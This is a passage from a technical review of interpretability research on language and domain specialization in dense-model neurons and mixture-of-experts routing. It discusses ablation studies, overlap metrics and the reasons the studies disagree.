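| Spanish | 0.79 | 1.62 | 1.50 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Vietnamese | 0.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Indonesian | 0.63 | 1.09 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 1.32 | 0.06 |
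| Japanese | 1.09 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.02 |

Each language lost the most points when its own neurons were silenced, so the method does select neurons that matter more for the target language. But French lost 1.62 points and Spanish 1.50 when the Spanish neurons were silenced, and silencing the Vietnamese neurons hurt French and Spanish about as much as Vietnamese. Some of this effect on other languages comes from overlap between the sets of neurons. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons are the same, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that the method calls a neuron "specific" even if several languages share it.

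### Language, script or vocabulary

Most of the selected neurons are in the first and last few layers, close to the input and output tokens, so they might respond to characters or common words rather than to a language as such. One of Tang and colleagues' examples is consistent with this. When they silenced the neurons for Simplified Chinese, the model answered in a mixture of English and Traditional Chinese, which writes the same language in different characters.

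Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, tested whether the neurons track the language itself by rewriting text in the Latin alphabet and repeating the selection. The native and romanized versions of a language such as Hindi shared few neurons, whereas they would have shared most of them if the neurons tracked the language. Their overlap (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one of the two sets) was typically below 0.3. Romanized text also shared almost no neurons with English.

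Shuffling the words in each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, the overlap between the neurons selected for the original and shuffled text often exceeded 0.7, so repeating the selection does not by itself produce a new set of neurons. The larger models could translate romanized text fairly well, so unfamiliarity with it is not a full explanation either.

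The script-bound neurons still affect what the model writes. In Llama-3.2-1B, Verma and colleagues took the neurons that appeared only for Hindi in its own script and replaced their activations with the averages for English. Perplexity fell to 0.31 times its normal value, but only because the model switched to fluent English. The same kind of intervention in Llama-3-8B raised perplexity almost eightfold. Replacing the activations of neurons that appeared in both scripts changed perplexity by only about 5%.

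Most of these units would thus be more accurately labeled something like "neurons for Hindi in Devanagari script" than "Hindi neurons." Vocabulary and spelling, which the shuffling test leaves unchanged, might explain the separate neurons for French, Spanish and Vietnamese. Script cannot, because all three languages use the Latin alphabet. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) reports a finding consistent with this explanation. The entropy method has trouble finding separate neurons for C# and Java, which closely resemble other programming languages in the sample.

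### Activity in a language and the ability to use it

A neuron that is active only in Vietnamese may be unnecessary for understanding the language. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) silenced neurons in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and gave the model multiple-choice tests in three languages. When they silenced the neurons selected for Vietnamese by entropy, the model's Vietnamese score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.3%.

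Le and Li's own method traces each prediction back through the network, gives every neuron a share of the credit, and selects neurons whose credit in the target language is concentrated in a few large values. Silencing the neurons selected for Vietnamese reduced the Vietnamese score to 22.3%, no better than guessing among four answers. But it also reduced the English score from 45.8% to 35.2%, nearly as low as silencing the neurons selected for English did (34.8%). The Chinese score was 33.1% after silencing the neurons selected for Chinese, and lower, at 31.7%, after silencing random ones. Le and Li describe the selected neurons as selective but not exclusive, which fits the Vietnamese result but not the Chinese one.

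The entropy method may do poorly here because a multiple-choice test requires the model to read a language but write very little of it. Other results also suggest that the selected neurons mostly affect which language the model writes in. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) finds that adjusting them improves accuracy in languages with little training data by less than one percentage point. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) selects neurons that move the model's internal representation towards the output language. When these neurons were silenced, models sometimes gave a coherent answer in the wrong language, such as answering a Japanese question in Chinese.

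Simply removing the signal from language neurons may also be less effective in newer models. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), setting these neurons to zero was not enough to make Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo fall back on another language. The experimenters had to set them to −1 and −2.5, which adds a new signal as well as removing the old one. However, *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) confirms that silencing language neurons raises perplexity mostly in the target language. Also silencing neurons that several languages share strengthened the effect with little harm to the other languages.

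### Neurons for subjects and kinds of reasoning

Evidence that neurons favor a subject such as medicine or law is stronger when the experimenters also tested other subjects. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) silenced the neurons with the highest average activation on medical text. Silencing the top 1% reduced medical performance by 20%, and silencing the top 5% reduced it by 62.6%. The neurons were chosen without comparing medicine with other subjects, so they may be just as important for cooking or history.

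*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) identified neurons that influenced each of seven tasks in seven models. A small set influenced all seven tasks. With these excluded, suppressing the other neurons identified for a task reduced performance only on that task. The three legal tasks were a partial exception, because they shared relatively many neurons and performance on them tended to fall together, although they covered different jurisdictions.

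The broadest test so far covers 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran it on six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They measured each neuron's importance by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two prompts by how sensitive the answer is to that activation.

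Among the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, the average overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The researchers then replaced these neurons' activations with those from the alternative prompt and measured accuracy on all the other tasks:

| Domain of the neurons | Fall in accuracy, same domain | Fall in accuracy, other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language (mainly grammar) | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
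| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Han and colleagues also found evidence that vocabulary alone does not explain the grouping. Physical tasks mention materials and social tasks mention feelings, so neurons for those words could have produced it. But GPT-2 separated only language from the rest, even though it represents the meanings of such words. It cannot do the reasoning tasks. The similarity of the prompts also did not fully explain the overlap between tasks.

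These figures may still overstate the separation. A neuron with the same activation on both prompts in a pair gets an importance of zero, even if the model needs it to answer both. Neurons that play the same preparatory role in "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" therefore never reach the top 0.1%, and these may be the neurons that different domains share.

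## Whether experts in language models divide text by topic

Researchers have to choose a threshold or an importance score to count the neurons that serve a language or a subject. Experts are easier to count because routing records show which experts processed each token. Researchers have used these records to look for a division by topic in many MoE language models and have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same model.

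### Three reports from 2024

The developers of Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral AI, compared how often each expert ran on tokens from different parts of the Pile, a large text collection with labeled sources such as arXiv papers, GitHub code and PubMed articles. According to Lasy and colleagues, the developers found little variation between sources and concluded that routing followed syntax more closely than topic.

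The developers of OpenMoE, an early open MoE model, compared routing across datasets sorted by topic, language and task, and found no coherent pattern, according to Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2025) in *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models*. Routing depended instead on the token itself, and some experts favored special characters or auxiliary verbs. These preferences formed early in training and often did not depend on the surrounding text, as Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*.

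The developers of OLMoE, a smaller open model, also compared how often experts ran on text from different sources, but they found that experts ran clearly more often on some sources than on others. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite the OLMoE report as an example of text from different domains activating markedly different experts.

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the two earlier results reflect how those models were trained. Developers can build an MoE model by "upcycling", or copying the feed-forward network of a trained dense model into every expert. The experts then start out identical, which probably explains why Mixtral's remained so similar. They attribute OpenMoE's result to insufficient training. In gpt-oss-20b, a newer model from OpenAI, they compared the experts that ran on the word "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming. The first layer used many of the same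 experts in both cases, but later layers shared fewer. In that model, the token therefore predicts routing well only in the first layers.

### The Mixtral analysis on a newer model

Lasy and colleagues repeated the Mixtral analysis on gpt-oss-20b, which runs 4 of the 32 experts in each layer. They recorded the routing of about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, then calculated every expert's lift for every source in an early, a middle and a late layer. The lifts clustered tightly around 1, whereas most would be near zero and a few very high if each source had its own experts. Some experts, however, had much higher lifts for GitHub or arXiv.

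This is good evidence that the experts don't partition the Pile by source, but a few specialists could still exist. If an expert with the average load of one token in eight ran on half of all GitHub tokens, its lift for GitHub would be 4, while the other 31 experts would have an average lift of about 0.9. Even if each of the 16 sources had one such expert, only 16 of the 512 expert-source pairs in a layer would have a high lift, and a chart of all the pairs would still peak near 1.

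A text's source is also only a rough proxy for its topic. Web pages can be about law, medicine or cooking, and arXiv papers cover many sciences in a similar style. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that experts might divide text in ways that don't match the Pile's labels. Their own explanation is that each expert responds to many narrow, unrelated features, which occur in all the sources.

### One word with two meanings

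Olson and colleagues tested whether experts divide text by the meaning of a single word, which is narrower than topic. They studied six models with between 8 and 256 experts per layer, including DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The first test used 1,000 pairs of sentences that share a word. In some pairs the word has the same meaning, and in others it has different meanings, as in "carry your camping gear" and "sound carries well over water". The second test kept the sentence and replaced one word with a close equivalent or a less similar word, so that a "glorious" show became "splendid" or "notable". Each prompt asked for a definition of the word and included the start of an answer that repeated the word.

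Two sets of experts can overlap by chance, especially in a model with few experts. To correct for this, Olson and colleagues used the score

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

where o is the number of experts that ran in both cases, k is the number that run on each token and N is the number available. Two random choices share k²/N experts on average. In DeepSeek-R1, k is 8 and N is 256, so chance alone would give an overlap of 0.25. If five experts ran in both cases, the score would be 4.75 / 7.75, or about 0.61.

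In all six models, the overlap was higher when the meaning stayed the same, and chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The difference was largest in the middle layers and tended to increase with model size, but it was only a few hundredths on a scale where 1 means identical experts. Routing in these models depends on meaning as well as on the token, but most of the overlap between two uses of a word remains when its meaning changes. Neither test shows that any expert is reserved for a topic.

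### Boosting one expert for mathematics

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer yes for all ten models they tested, which have between 3.8 and 120 billion parameters. Instead of comparing routing across subjects, they looked for experts that handle the most informative tokens within one subject:

1. Estimate how much each token in a question affects the model's prediction error. Label the highest-scoring tokens "domain-specific" and the rest "common". The domain-specific share is usually between 15% and 50%.
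2. Give each expert the score g = P(e) × [P(specific) − P(common)]. P(e) is how often the expert runs on the subject's tokens, and the other two terms are the shares of its tokens with each label.
3. Multiply the router's weight for the highest-scoring expert by 3, and see whether the model answers more questions correctly.

For example, if an expert runs on 40% of the tokens in mathematics questions, and 70% of those tokens are domain-specific, its score is 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.16.

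Do and colleagues tried this on a tenth of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test. Boosting one expert improved every model, by 3% to 45%. The result shows that small changes to routing can improve answers, but it is weak evidence that the boosted experts specialize in mathematics. The score g does not compare mathematics with other subjects, so an expert that handled informative tokens in every subject would score highly in all of them. Do and colleagues also compared each boosted model with the original, not with a version in which a random expert received the same boost.

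Further results from the same study suggest that the gains may have little to do with the subject. In gpt-oss-120b, boosting experts chosen for chemistry raised accuracy on chemistry questions from 50.2% to 79.2%. But a rival method that boosts experts associated with "thinking" raised it to 78.0%. In gpt-oss-20b, accuracy in biology changed as follows:

| Number of biology experts adjusted | Multiplier | Accuracy in biology |
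|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.4% |
| 20 | 5 | 78.7% |
| 20 | 10 | 77.0% |
| 20 | 50 | 68.0% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 77.0% |

A multiplier of 0.1, which would normally weaken these experts, slightly raised accuracy. If the experts held the model's knowledge of biology, the multiplier should have reduced accuracy. Boosting only the five or ten highest-scoring experts, which should have been the most specialized in biology, reduced accuracy to about 73%.

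### A shared core in every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few experts dominate whatever the subject. They studied OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine domains such as mathematics, biomedicine, and business and law. They looked for what they call a Standing Committee in each layer:

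1. Run each question through the model and record the weight that the router gives each expert, by default at the last token of the prompt.
2. Average these weights over all the questions in a domain. The result is the expert's contribution index for that domain.
3. Rank the experts by this index and list the top k for each domain, where k is the number that the model runs on each token.
4. Keep the experts that make the list in more than 80% of the domains. Calculate each one's average rank and how much its rank varies.
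5. Leave out any expert if another has both a better average rank and a steadier one. Those that remain are the committee.

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared two domains by dividing the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.87 in all three models. In a model that runs eight experts, two lists would therefore typically share seven or eight, whereas random lists of 8 from 64 experts would share one on average. The committees had one to five members and received between 14% and 71% of the router's total weight, depending on the model and layer. Committees appeared even in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has two additional experts that run on every token and are meant to handle what all text has in common.

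Two of the supporting arguments are weaker than the overlap itself. Wang, Xu and colleagues note that the committees stay small even in a model with 128 experts, but the definition makes this likely, because few candidates can pass its last step. They also measured how unequally the experts contribute, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for equal shares and approaches 1 for extreme inequality. They found 0.90 for OLMoE and 0.95 for Qwen3, and suggest that larger pools of experts strengthen the dominance of a few. But a layer that always used the same 8 of 64 experts equally would have a coefficient of 0.88, and one that used 8 of 128 would have 0.94, so most of the difference between the two models comes from their number of experts.

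The committees' membership also changes with the number of experts running. When the researchers repeated the analysis of OLMoE with six experts instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained. With 12 or 16, fewer than 30% did.

To find out what the committees do, Wang, Xu and colleagues looked at individual tokens in OLMoE and Qwen3. Across domains, the models sent words that frame a question, such as "Which" and "Suppose", and common words like "the" and "in" to the same experts in the committee. They spread chemical symbols, biomedical names and financial terms over many experts. The researchers conclude that a core of experts handles reasoning structure and syntax, while experts outside the core supply knowledge of particular subjects.

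The evidence for the core is better than the evidence for the edge. The researchers counted a link between a token and an expert only if it recurred in at least three domains. A chemical symbol rarely appears in that many, so technical terms could hardly have qualified even if one expert had handled them all. The fact that technical terms are scattered over many experts also doesn't show that any of those experts specializes in chemistry or finance.

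Blocking the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct answers from 39% to 12% for an early layer, 9% for a middle layer and 3% for a late one. In each case, the model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, compared with 3% normally. On the questions it did answer, it did worse than random guessing among four options. This looks more like a breakdown in the ability to give an answer than a loss of knowledge. Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically compare this with blocking other experts that run equally often.

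### The last token of a multiple-choice question

A more basic problem is that the overlap of 0.87 comes from only the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject, such as a request for the answer, and the model then has to choose a letter in both law and chemistry. Similar routing at that token would be unsurprising even if the experts divided the preceding text by subject.

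Load balancing is another reason to doubt that these experts dominate everywhere. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the weight. If they did so on every token, the other 60 would share only 29.5%, an imbalance that load balancing is meant to prevent. The committee therefore probably dominates more at the last token than across the whole text.

Wang, Xu and colleagues checked whether the result depends on the multiple-choice format by applying the same procedure to 1,000 passages of web text in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In the layers they reported, they again found committees of one to four experts, which received 12% to 66% of the weight. Web pages don't share a standard ending, so the question format is unlikely to be the only cause of the concentration. However, the passages were in ten languages, and the researchers grouped them by language (European, Asian,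 Middle Eastern and other) instead of by topic. The check shows that a few experts receive much of the weight across languages, but it doesn't show whether they do so across subjects.

Web text also produced mostly different committees. In the 14 layers for which the researchers list members, the web-text committees have 28 members in total, and only 8 of them also belong to the MMLU committee in the same layer. About one would match by chance, so some experts do dominate on both kinds of text. But most of the experts common to all nine MMLU subjects do not dominate on web pages.

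### Languages at both ends, subjects in the middle

MoE models divide languages more clearly than topics, but mainly in their first and last layers. Bandarkar and colleagues gave Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, Phi-3.5-MoE and OLMoE the same sentences in English and 12 other languages. For each sentence, they averaged the router's weights over the tokens and measured how much this average differed from that of the English version. The difference was generally large in the first and last layers and small in between. The main exception was OLMoE, which its developers trained for English. It showed this pattern clearly for French and Chinese, which it can partly process, but not for most of the other languages.

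The models also did better at reading comprehension in languages that they routed like English in the middle layers. The correlation between a language's routing difference from English in those layers and the model's reading comprehension was between −0.80 and −0.95 in OLMoE and between −0.40 and −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b.

Bandarkar and colleagues found that the routing of mathematics problems and medical text differed most from that of general text in the middle layers, though less strongly than the routing of different languages differs in the early and late layers. The researchers then identified the middle-layer experts that ran more often on English mathematics or medical text than on general text, and made the router favor them when the model answered questions in other languages. This raised scores by 1% to 2% consistently across three models and more than 15 languages. Favoring experts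 in other layers, or experts that specialize in particular languages, made the results worse.

The gains are much smaller than those Do and colleagues report, but they are better evidence that experts specialize in a subject. Bandarkar and colleagues chose the experts by comparison with other text, and the failed interventions show that favoring an arbitrary group of experts does not help. Even so, mathematics problems differ from general sentences in format as well as subject, so an expert that specializes in step-by-step word problems could pass the same test.

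Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, used ablation to test the division by language. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, they took the 15 experts that ran most often on a given language. They called an expert exclusive to that language if the language accounted for more than 40% of the expert's activity, with ten languages weighted equally. An expert equally active in all ten would have 10% of its activity in each. Exclusive experts were common in the early and late layers and rare in the middle.

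The researchers then blocked each language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers and tested the model on mathematics problems in eight languages. The table gives the average accuracy and how consistently the model answered in the right language.

| Layers with blocked experts | Accuracy, same language | Accuracy, other languages | Right language, same language | Right language, other languages |
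|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 84.5% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Early | 73.1% | 83.3% | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Middle | 83.6% | 84.2% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Late | 78.4% | 84.2% | 56.9% | 90.8% |

Blocking the early experts mainly damaged understanding. Accuracy fell from 54.8% to 6.8% in Swahili and from 84.8% to 53.6% in Bengali, but barely changed in Spanish and English. Blocking the late experts mainly affected which language the model wrote in. For French problems, the consistency score fell from 88.0% to 3.6%, although accuracy rose slightly. Silencing language neurons in dense models can similarly produce coherent answers in the wrong language.

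The small effects in other languages make this stronger evidence of a division than routing counts alone. The result for the middle layers is harder to interpret because they had few exclusive experts to block. Some of the exclusive experts may respond to a script instead of a language, as many neurons in dense models do, but script can't explain the large loss in Swahili, which uses the Latin alphabet.

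### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement must come from what the researchers measured, because results conflict even for the same model. OLMoE's developers found that its experts had clear domain preferences, while Wang, Xu and colleagues found that it used nearly the same experts in every domain. Gpt-oss-20b's experts receive text from each source in the Pile almost in proportion to that source's share, yet the model's middle layers route mathematics and medicine differently from general text.

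Which tokens a study measures may matter most. Bandarkar and colleagues averaged routing over whole sentences because it varies more from token to token than hidden states do, for example with part of speech and position. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that prompts with different meanings can activate nearly identical experts, especially in deeper layers, but that the experts diverge once the model starts generating its answer. They point out that studies of domain experts often rely on short test questions, such as those in MMLU, which have fewer than 100 tokens. Such studies would miss any division that appears only in a long answer.

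The choice of which layers to study can also reverse a conclusion. In Qwen3, experts divide text strongly by language in the first and last layers, but much less in the middle. Averaging over all the layers could hide a division by subject that exists mainly in the middle.

Some categories of text are easier to tell apart than others. Code and French have distinctive characters and vocabulary, whereas two MMLU subjects may share the same style of English and question format. Finding that experts specialize in GitHub text therefore doesn't imply that they specialize in law or biology. Training also affects specialization. Upcycling may have affected it in Mixtral, and load balancing over small batches can weaken it.

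Finally, researchers compare their results with different baselines, so they could draw different conclusions from the same routing data. Suppose a sample contains equal amounts of general and medical text, and an expert runs on 55% of the general tokens and 90% of the medical ones. The expert would probably be among the top experts for both, so a comparison of top-k lists would count it as part of a shared core. Its lift for medicine would be only 1.24, which is fairly close to 1 and could be reported as almost no specialization. But the difference of 35 percentage points would exceed the 30-point threshold that Bandarkar and colleagues used to identify specialized experts in Qwen3, so it could also be reported as a medical expert.

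## What the inputs sent to one expert have in common

Counting routed tokens by domain shows where an expert's inputs come from, but not what they have in common. In a model with few experts, the average expert runs on too many tokens for them all to share something very narrow. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token and gpt-oss-20b runs 4 of 32, so the average expert in either model runs on one token in eight. An expert with a narrow specialty must therefore run much less often than average or process many tokens outside its specialty.

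Four studies from 2026 give different accounts of what an expert does with the text it receives. Herbst and colleagues argue that it performs a narrow task, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a markup language for mathematical documents. Lasy and colleagues argue that it handles a set of unrelated features. According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, tokens go to the same experts when their hidden states are similar, and this similarity may not match any category a person would recognize. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, find that the neurons inside experts divide up the domains more clearly than the experts do.

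### Experts that appear to perform one task

An expert can run on a token without contributing much, so Herbst and colleagues looked for the inputs on which each expert contributes most. They labeled the experts in selected layers of OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, as follows:

1. Take a random 32-token snippet from each of about 62,500 documents in the Pile.
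2. For each token that the expert processes, multiply the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector. Score each snippet by its highest value.
3. Collect the expert's 40 highest-scoring snippets. Show 20 of them to a language model, along with the next tokens that the expert's output promotes most.
4. Ask the language model to describe the expert's role in 3 to 12 words.

The table gives some examples. Layer numbers start at 0, so layer 15 is the last in OLMoE.

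| Model and layer | Where the expert's output is largest | What the expert promotes |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Chemical word endings, such as "amine" in "glutamine" | Other pieces of rare chemical terms |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Legal and patent documents | "patents", "inventor" |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Symbols in LaTeX formulas | Closing braces |
| ERNIE, layer 15 | Conjunctions, such as "and" in "boots and the like" | "alike", "like" |
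| Qwen3, layer 44 | Iranian provinces, counties and districts | Place names and census phrases |

Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts are neither broad domain specialists nor simple detectors of particular tokens. The LaTeX expert is active mainly in one kind of document, but its role is better described as closing brackets than as mathematics. They also see a loose order, with experts for word formation in early layers, then grammar, then subject knowledge, and formatting in the last layers, though the patent expert in layer 4 is an exception.

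To measure specialization without relying on a language model's labels, they sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens. The specialization score compares an expert's use of these clusters with the average for its layer:

S = ½ Σ P(c) log₂[P(c) / M(c)] + ½ Σ Q(c) log₂[Q(c) / M(c)]

Here P(c) is the share of the expert's tokens that belong to cluster c, Q(c) is the average of this share over all the experts in the layer, and M(c) is halfway between them. The score is 0 if the expert matches the average and 1 if P and Q have no clusters in common. The researchers then subtract the score that a random sample of the same size would get. For comparison, if there were only two clusters and an expert drew half its tokens from one that supplies 10% of an average expert's tokens, its score would be about 0.15 before the subtraction.

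They calculated the score once for the tokens that the router sends to the expert (its input) and once for the tokens that the expert promotes (its output). Three experts in OLMoE had these scores:

| Expert | Input, 10 clusters | Input, 5,000 clusters | Output, 10 clusters | Output, 5,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.012 | 0.065 | 0.049 | 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.417 |
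| Asian and African names (layer 9) | 0.112 | 0.176 | 0.033 | 0.130 |

The bracket expert receives nearly the same mix of tokens as the average expert in its layer but promotes a small set of closing symbols. The expert for names, by contrast, receives fragments such as "iy", "az" and "awa" and promotes a wide variety of word pieces. An expert can therefore be specialized in the tokens it receives, the tokens it promotes, or both.

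Output scores in late layers are much higher with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and Herbst and colleagues also argue from this that experts must perform narrow tasks. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between input and output. Merging small clusters into larger ones can never raise this kind of score, so scores tend to rise with the number of clusters whether an expert's specialty is broad or narrow.

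The input score has a different weakness. It ignores context. The role-playing expert receives mostly common words such as "and", "of" and "into", so its input score is low. But its output is largest when these words occur in text about combat rules or character classes. A low input score therefore doesn't show that an expert's inputs are unrelated.

The labels also describe only a small part of what an expert processes. In a sample of two million tokens, the average OLMoE expert runs on about 250,000, but its label comes from 20 short snippets. Even those snippets can vary. For one expert in layer 11, the language model wrote a label about completing abbreviations because 11 of the 20 snippets contained "i.e." In the others, the expert responded to the "An" in "Answers", the "j" in "jungle" and the drive letter in a file path.

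Other labels join things with no obvious connection. One ERNIE expert responds to the preposition "for" and to digits in mathematical expressions, and another to variables in algebra and to Japanese honorifics. In layer 1 of OLMoE, many experts have almost the same label, for word fragments in proper nouns and technical terms. Such a label may be accurate, but it doesn't explain why a token goes to one of these experts instead of another.

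### What a linear router can tell apart

Routing depends on the hidden state alone. Proposition 1 in the study by Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick limits how differently a router can score two tokens with similar hidden states, hᵢ and hⱼ:

‖Phᵢ − Phⱼ‖ ≤ ‖PΠ‖ · ‖Π(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖ + ‖P(I − Π)(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖

P is the router's weight matrix, with one row for each expert, so Ph is the list of scores for hidden state h. The matrix Π keeps only the part of a vector along the main directions of the hidden states, and I − Π keeps the rest. ‖PΠ‖ is the largest factor by which the router can stretch a vector in the main directions. If this factor is 3, and two hidden states differ by 0.1 in the main directions and by almost nothing in the others, their lists of scores can differ by at most about 0.3.

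The proof splits the difference between the hidden states into these two parts and bounds the effect of each. It works because the router is linear, and it would hold for random weights too. The bound is also loose in practice, since the measured differences in scores on DeepSeek-V2-Lite were far below it. The proposition therefore guarantees that very similar hidden states get similar scores, but it doesn't accurately predict how similar those scores will be.

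OLMoE's router reduces a token's hidden state from 2,048 numbers to 64 scores, so the hidden state can change in at least 1,984 independent directions without affecting any score. This can explain why tokens with very different hidden states sometimes get similar scores. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe similarity between hidden states as "both necessary and sufficient" to explain similar expert use, but it isn't necessary, since these tokens get similar scores without it.

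Tokens with similar router scores can still go to different experts, because the router runs only the highest-scoring ones. If eight experts run and the eighth and ninth score 2.00 and 1.99, a tiny change can swap them. When researchers removed the less important directions from hidden states, keeping 1,200 of 2,048, the top-ranked expert usually stayed the same, but a different expert took sixth place for more than 40% of tokens. Some of these changes may be only swaps among the selected experts, but they still suggest that the choice of lower-ranked experts depends on fairly small details of the hidden state.

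Similarity between hidden states can explain why gpt-oss-20b sends "apple" in everyday text and "apple" in text about programming to increasingly different experts from layer to layer. In the first layer, the hidden state depends mostly on the word itself. Attention then adds information from the surrounding words in each layer, so the two hidden states move apart. Routing diverged similarly for a six-token sentence placed in everyday and medical contexts. These examples are only illustrations, but they agree with the larger test by Olson and colleagues.

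The same explanation applies to whole passages. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick averaged the hidden states in each of 100 passages of web text and 100 passages of mathematical text. The more similar two passages' averages were, the more similar their expert usage was. Passages from different sources usually had less similar hidden states than passages from the same source, so routing can differ between domains even if no expert is reserved for a particular domain.

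This still leaves open what similar hidden states have in common. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because the router and the rest of the model train together. The hidden states may be similar partly because they are sent to the same experts.

### Unrelated features in one expert

A linear router can send two unrelated kinds of input to the same expert. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions of length 1, and the expert's router weights are the sum of those directions. The router then gives the expert a score of 1 for a hidden state with either feature at strength 1, and a score of 0 for a hidden state with neither.

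Lasy and colleagues give an example from the middle of gpt-oss-20b, where one expert responds to all of these:

- words for injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister"
- code, formulas and legal citations, including their punctuation
- the ends of brand names and technical terms
- electronic components, such as diodes and resistors

They argue that most experts are like this because real text has far more fine-grained categories than a layer has experts. Each expert must therefore handle many categories, which could be similar (such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures) or unrelated.

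They expect unrelated categories mainly because of interference. As with the three features that share a plane, two features can share neurons with little interference if they seldom occur together. Suppose each of two features is present on 1% of tokens. If they are independent, both are present on one token in 10,000. If they are so closely related that half the tokens with one also have the other, both are present on one token in 200. The related pair interferes 50 times as often, so an expert might do better to combine unrelated features, such as bruises and diodes, than related ones, such as bruises and blisters.

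Lasy and colleagues support this argument with research on superposition in neurons, but they did not measure interference within experts. The argument also leaves out a possible benefit of grouping similar categories, since they may need some of the same knowledge. An expert that handled both diseases and drugs could use what it had learned about one to process the other. The theory alone isn't enough to determine whether this benefit outweighs the interference.

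To test their account, the researchers used sparse-autoencoder features to represent the fine-grained categories. They selected 20 features for each expert:

1. For each token, calculate the expert's margin, which is its router score minus the score it has to beat in order to run.
2. For each active feature, estimate how much the feature adds to the margin.
3. Average the positive contributions over tokens that the expert processed, and subtract the average over tokens that it did not.
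4. Assign each feature to the expert for which this difference is largest, then keep each expert's top 20.

A language model described each feature, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's 20 features would all fall into one cluster if the expert served a single domain, and into about 16.6 clusters on average if the features were chosen at random. They actually fell into an average of 10.8 clusters in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b.

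The experts are therefore much more mixed than pure domain experts but less mixed than a random selection of features. The gap from random may be smaller than it appears, because the random figure of 16.6 clusters assumes that all clusters are the same size. If five clusters held half the features and the other 45 shared the rest equally, a random selection would cover only about 13.4 clusters.

Other choices may exaggerate the mixture. A real domain such as medicine could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so one cluster is too strict a standard for a domain expert. Each feature can also belong to only one expert. If two experts specialized in medicine and one responded slightly more strongly to every medical feature, that expert would get all of them. The other expert's list would contain only its weaker and perhaps less related features.

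Routing also depends on many features at once, since a classifier given only a token's strongest feature predicted its experts far less accurately than one given all 128. This fits the view that the features are unrelated, but a router that combined many closely related features would produce the same result. The cluster counts are therefore better evidence for that view.

### Domains divided among the neurons inside experts

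If one expert serves several unrelated domains, it might use different neurons for each. Zhou and colleagues tested this in six models, using text about general conversation, mathematics, medicine and code, as well as text in Chinese. Except for code, each subject came in two formats, ordinary text and multiple-choice questions, which made nine groups in all. The researchers gave each neuron in each expert an importance score for each group:

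I = |w| √Σ(pa)²

The sum runs over all the tokens in the group. For each token, p is the router's weight for the neuron's expert (zero if the expert doesn't run) and a is the neuron's activation. The size of the neuron's outgoing weights is |w|. Suppose a neuron's expert runs on two tokens with router weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the neuron's activations are 3 and 4, and |w| is 2. The neuron's importance is then 2 × √(1.5² + 0.8²) = 3.4.

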